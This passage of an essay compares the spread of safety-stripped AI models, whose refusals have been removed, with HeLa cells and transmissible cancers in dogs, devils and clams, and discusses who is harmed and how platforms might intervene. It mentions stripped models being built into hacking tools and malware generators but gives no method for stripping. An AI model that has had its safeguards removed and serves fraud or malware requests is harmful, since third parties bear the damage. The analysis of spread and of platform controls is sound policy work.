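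Tumours also accumulate changes, because a cell passes every mutation on to its descendants. A downloaded file is identical to its source, so changes accumulate only when people build on one another's derivatives. Some do, and a few lineages on Hugging Face are nearly 40 generations long. But most uncompressed stripped models seem to be only a step or two from an ordinary one. When a better base model comes out, makers strip it and abandon the old lineage along with any damage it has accumulated, whereas a tumour cannot start again from a healthy cell.

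### Who bears the harm

An ordinary cancer limits its own spread by harming the body it lives in. *Gene expression in soft-shell clam (Mya arenaria) transmissible cancer reveals survival mechanisms* explains that a cancer typically lasts no longer than its host, because it either regresses or dies with the host.

People who adopt stripped models mostly benefit from them, or expect to, and when a stripped model does serious harm, it usually harms someone else. For example, 10a Labs describes one GitHub user who maintains a hacking tool and a malware generator built on the same stripped model. Other users have given the hacking tool 201 stars and the malware generator 25. The people whose computers such tools might damage have no say in whether the model gets copied, so the damage doesn't reduce demand for it.

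Adopters suffer some of the harm themselves, for example when a model gives bad medical advice or its repository contains a virus. They then have a reason to stop using the model and warn others, which may limit its spread somewhat, though less reliably than a fatal disease limits its own. Someone who gets confident but wrong advice may never find out that it was wrong. When adopters use a model for fraud, hacking or abuse, any limit has to come from someone else, such as a platform, a developer or a court.

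### Adopters as part of the environment

A defender of the comparison could reply that no cell multiplies unaided. Tumour cells need a blood supply and chemical signals from the tissue around them, and that tissue stops many of them from dividing. Spiegelman's RNA depended entirely on an enzyme to copy it. On this view, adopters are the stripped models' environment, and a model that people like to copy is fit in the same sense as a cell that grows well in a particular organ.

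This is right as far as the definition of selection goes. Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation both concern how many descendants each variant leaves, whatever the cause. Adopters' preferences don't change this, because pollinators have preferences too. A bee learns which flowers give the most nectar and returns to them, so those plants set more seed and their descendants become more common. Biologists call this natural selection and don't regard the bee as a breeder. Someone who tries three role-play models and keeps the most entertaining one behaves much like the bee.

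Still, adopters differ from bees in ways that affect what happens next. Unlike bees, which move pollen without redesigning the flowers, some adopters alter the models. People can also act on what they expect to happen, while a bee responds only to flowers it has visited or that other bees have directed it to. Volunteers archived stripped models because they expected a takedown, and a company ordered one that did not exist because it expected customers.

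People can also change many choices with one decision. If the owners of the three largest repackaging accounts stopped, about half of the repackaging would stop until others took over. A registry could replace the default model for hundreds of applications. Tissue can also turn against a tumour, as when the immune system attacks it, but this involves no deliberate decision.

Adopters' ability to change course together makes it harder to predict which models will spread. If their tastes were a fixed environment, researchers could measure them once and make a lasting estimate. But if adopters read the estimate and change their behaviour, it may turn out wrong. Adopters may not use this ability, however. Biologists have long failed to change course together to stop a cancer that they themselves were spreading.

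### HeLa cells

In February 1951, a doctor at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without her knowledge or consent. Lacks died that October. The cells, known as HeLa, were the first human cells that researchers could keep growing indefinitely in a laboratory.

According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *HeLa Cell Line*, George Gey, whose laboratory grew the HeLa cells, offered vials of them to colleagues. Laboratories passed early stocks to one another informally, often in thermos flasks wrapped in newspaper, according to Weiskirchen (2026) in *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification*. A laboratory that gave away a vial kept its own culture, so it lost almost as little by sharing as a hosting platform loses when someone downloads a model. Researchers have since derived more than 300 strains and used HeLa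 in over 70,000 publications, according to *HeLa-CCL2 cell heterogeneity studied by single-cell DNA and RNA sequencing*.

HeLa also spread by accident. Discover's *No Longer Human* reports that the cells doubled in number every day and that a single one landing in a dish could overwhelm whatever else was growing there within a month. Suppose a dish holds a million cells that double every three days. After 30 days they would number about 1.02 billion, while one HeLa cell that doubles daily would have about 1.07 billion descendants. No dish can hold that many, but technicians regularly move some of the cells to fresh dishes, where the HeLa share keeps rising.

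In 1967 the geneticist Stanley Gartler showed that HeLa had taken over cultures of 18 other cell lines, which are populations of cells that laboratories keep growing. Walter Nelson-Rees later found HeLa in more than 40 lines, and Weiskirchen counts about 150 in the current register of misidentified lines. *Cell line authentication* examined 4,138 human cell lines in manuscripts submitted to journals over three years. Of these, 216 were misidentified, including 186 that another line had completely replaced. HeLa was the most frequent contaminant, at 44.4%.

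Nothing like this happens with stripped models, which don't grow over the other models in a folder. The nearest equivalent is a merge whose maker didn't mention a stripped parent, or an application whose users don't know which model it runs. Either can give people a stripped model they didn't ask for, but somebody still has to upload the model and somebody else has to use it.

#### The proposal to call HeLa a species

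In 1991 the biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed that HeLa was no longer human and named it as a new species, *Helacyton gartleri*, after Gartler. They argued that the cells live in a completely different environment from people, do not interbreed with them and evolve separately. Richard Strathmann, a marine biologist, made a similar case in the same issue of *Evolutionary Theory*, which Van Valen edited. Other journals had rejected Strathmann's paper on the grounds that evolution in a dish has little to do with evolution in nature.

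Strathmann answered that criticism by saying that "biomedical researchers are part of nature", as quoted in Discover. Van Valen added that organisms adapt to parks and cities, which people also made, and that modern corn cannot survive without human help any more than HeLa can. This is the argument that adopters are only the environment, and it works about as well for stripped models. It shows that something can depend on people and still evolve, which few biologists would deny. It doesn't show that people affect HeLa in the same way as weather or soil would, and the corn example suggests otherwise, because farmers made corn by choosing which plants to sow.

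The proposal never won much support. One objection was that HeLa cells have no stable set of chromosomes. Frattini, Fabbri and colleagues (2015), in *High variability of genomic instability and gene expression profiling*, compared four batches of the cells and found differences so large that the same experiment could lead to different conclusions. Copies of a stripped model do not drift apart in this way, so two people who download the same file will still have the same model in twenty years if their disks last.

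#### What researchers did when they knew

Gartler and Nelson-Rees met disbelief and resentment, and in 1981 *Nature* accused Nelson-Rees of vigilantism. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, found 32,755 articles based on misidentified cells of all kinds, and estimated that about half a million other papers cite them.

Horbach and Halffman also looked at what happened after a mistake became public. In 2001 researchers reported that ALVA-31, supposedly a distinct line of prostate cancer cells, was identical to an older line called PC-3. Horbach and Halffman found 56 articles that referred to ALVA-31, of which 22 appeared after that report, the most recent in 2016. Twenty of the 22 used the cells, and only two mentioned the problem. One team tried to rule out an effect specific to one cell type by testing its ALVA-31 results on PC-3 cells, which were the same line.

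These researchers had good reason to avoid the wrong cells, and checking a culture now takes half a day and costs less than €40, according to Weiskirchen. People who adopt stripped models have much less reason to change, since most of them have the model they wanted. Biologists took decades to act on a problem that damaged their own work, so adopters seem unlikely to abandon stripped models together for the sake of strangers.

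Institutions had more success. About 65% of the manuscripts in the journal study arrived without valid proof of the cells' identity. The editors sent them back, and the authors eventually supplied valid documents for 74.7% of all the cell lines. A model platform could similarly require uploaders to state what a model came from and whether anyone had removed its refusals, and then check a sample of the uploads. This would work only if the platform rejected uploads that didn't comply, as the journals did with manuscripts.

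### Cancers that pass between animals

A few cancers outlive their first host by spreading living cells to new hosts. Weinandt, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Atlantic to Pacific*, count at least ten such lineages in clams, mussels and other bivalves, two in Tasmanian devils and one in dogs. That makes about 13 known origins in nature, whereas people have separately removed safety training from AI models thousands of times in little more than two years.

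The dog cancer, canine transmissible venereal tumour, spreads when dogs mate. Baez-Ortega, Gori and colleagues (2019), in *Somatic evolution and global expansion of an ancient transmissible cancer lineage*, sequenced the protein-coding DNA of 546 tumours from 43 countries. They dated the cancer using a type of mutation that accumulates at a steady rate, much as Bozic and colleagues used passenger mutations. The cancer began in a single dog between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago, probably in Central or Northern Asia, and stayed in the region for thousands of years. It reached the Americas about 500 years ago with early colonial contact. About 200 years later it spread from the Americas, entering Africa at least five times, and by about a century ago it was present in dogs worldwide.

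Baez-Ortega and colleagues attribute the tumour's expansion across oceans to dogs travelling with people, probably by sea. Like a stripped model, the tumour spread when people made it easier to carry. The sailors presumably took no interest in the tumour, and an automated conversion service converts models regardless of whether they have been stripped.

The transmissible dog cancer has adapted little since its early evolution. Baez-Ortega and colleagues found several likely driver mutations from before the tumours' last common ancestor, but little sign that later mutations helped the cells spread. Most of the cancer's later evolution was drift. A stripped model similarly undergoes its main change at the start, and its later success may owe more to luck, defaults and fashion than to further changes in its weights.

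But Baez-Ortega and colleagues suggest that a process called Muller's ratchet may be lowering the tumour's fitness. The tumour reproduces without sex, so a lineage cannot easily lose a harmful mutation, and when the least damaged lineages die out by chance, nothing restores the undamaged version. The cancer has escaped some of the damage by taking in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, from the dogs it infects. It has done so at least five times, according to *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*.

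Merging has a similar effect, since makers can use a healthy model to restore abilities that a stripped one has lost. They can also download the original file and start again, which a tumour cannot do. The ratchet makes damage permanent only if every undamaged copy disappears, and a hosting platform that keeps old versions prevents that.

#### Harm to the host

The transmissible cancers also show that harming a host limits spread only under certain conditions. The dog tumour generally regresses after three to nine months without killing the dog, and *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea* describes a stable coexistence that developed over thousands of years. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the older of the two devil cancers is nearly 100% lethal. It has still spread through most of the devils' range since its discovery in 1996. Devils pass it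 on by biting, usually before the disease kills them.

The devil cancer is also the clearest example of displacement. *Evolution and lineage dynamics of a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* analysed 648 tumours collected between 2003 and 2018. The lineage had split early into five branches. Three spread widely and two died out, and one branch replaced others at several sites. To see whether stripped models displace one another in this way, researchers would need repeated counts of the versions people were using on each platform.

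When a contagious cancer harms its hosts, the host population may evolve protection. Weinandt and colleagues see evidence of this in soft-shell clams on the Atlantic coast. Outbreaks there had reached up to 90% of clams in some places, but only about 1% to 5% have the cancer now, and in roughly half of those the disease no longer progresses. The cancer was previously known only on the Atlantic coast, but accidental human transport probably brought it to Puget Sound, on the west coast of the United States. At one site there, the researchers found it in 45% of clams in 2022 and 81% in 2024. They expect the western clams to go through a similar die-off and recovery.

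No such feedback reaches stripped models, because the people they harm are not the people who copy them. A bank's customers may learn to recognise fraud, but the fraudster's model remains just as useful for writing stories, so other people will go on copying it.

The dog tumour suggests how outsiders can intervene. It largely disappeared from many Western countries during the twentieth century after people began to manage and remove free-roaming dogs. Nobody had to find every tumour, because dogs that rarely met unfamiliar dogs rarely caught it. Platforms could likewise make stripped models harder to come across without finding every copy. The results might not last as long, however, because a tumour dies out when it has no new dogs to infect, but a model still works after years without use.

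### Which case fits best

| | HeLa cells | Dog tumour | Stripped models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origins | One patient, 1951 | One dog, 4,000 to 8,500 years ago | At least 1,055 producers since January 2024 |
| How copies arise | Cells divide in a dish that people feed | Cells divide in a dog | People copy files |
| How it reaches new places | Researchers share vials, and stray cells contaminate cultures | Dogs mate, and people transport dogs | People download and republish it |
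| Who benefits | Researchers | Nobody | Adopters |
| Who bears most of the harm | People who rely on studies of the wrong cells | The infected dog | Mostly third parties |
| Change over time | Batches grow apart | Mutations accumulate | Exact copies don't change |

HeLa is the closest match for a single popular stripped model. People chose to share the cells because they were useful, sharing them didn't use up the giver's supply, and much of the harm fell on people who had never handled them. The match is best for the vials that Gey and others sent out deliberately and worst for contamination, which depends on the cells' ability to divide on their own. The dog tumour better matches how a lineage can outlast its original host and travel with human trade, but dogs don't choose to catch it and gain nothing from it.

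The whole collection of cell lines that laboratories keep is a better match for the population of stripped models than HeLa, whose cells all descend from one tumour. Horbach and Halffman put the number of known lines at more than 80,000, most of them rarely used. Strathmann regarded HeLa as one especially successful example of a change that many cancer cells had gone through separately. Like stripped models, these lines have many independent origins, and their survival depends on people, who store some, share a few widely and forget the rest. Researchers can also make normal cells immortal on purpose, which is closer to stripping a model than anything a tumour does.

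The comparison with a cell collection fails on danger. Unlimited division kills the patient in whom a cancer arises, but in a dish it is mostly a convenience, because one person's cells rarely grow in another person's body. A model that doesn't refuse requests, however, is as useful to a fraudster as to a novelist wherever it is used.
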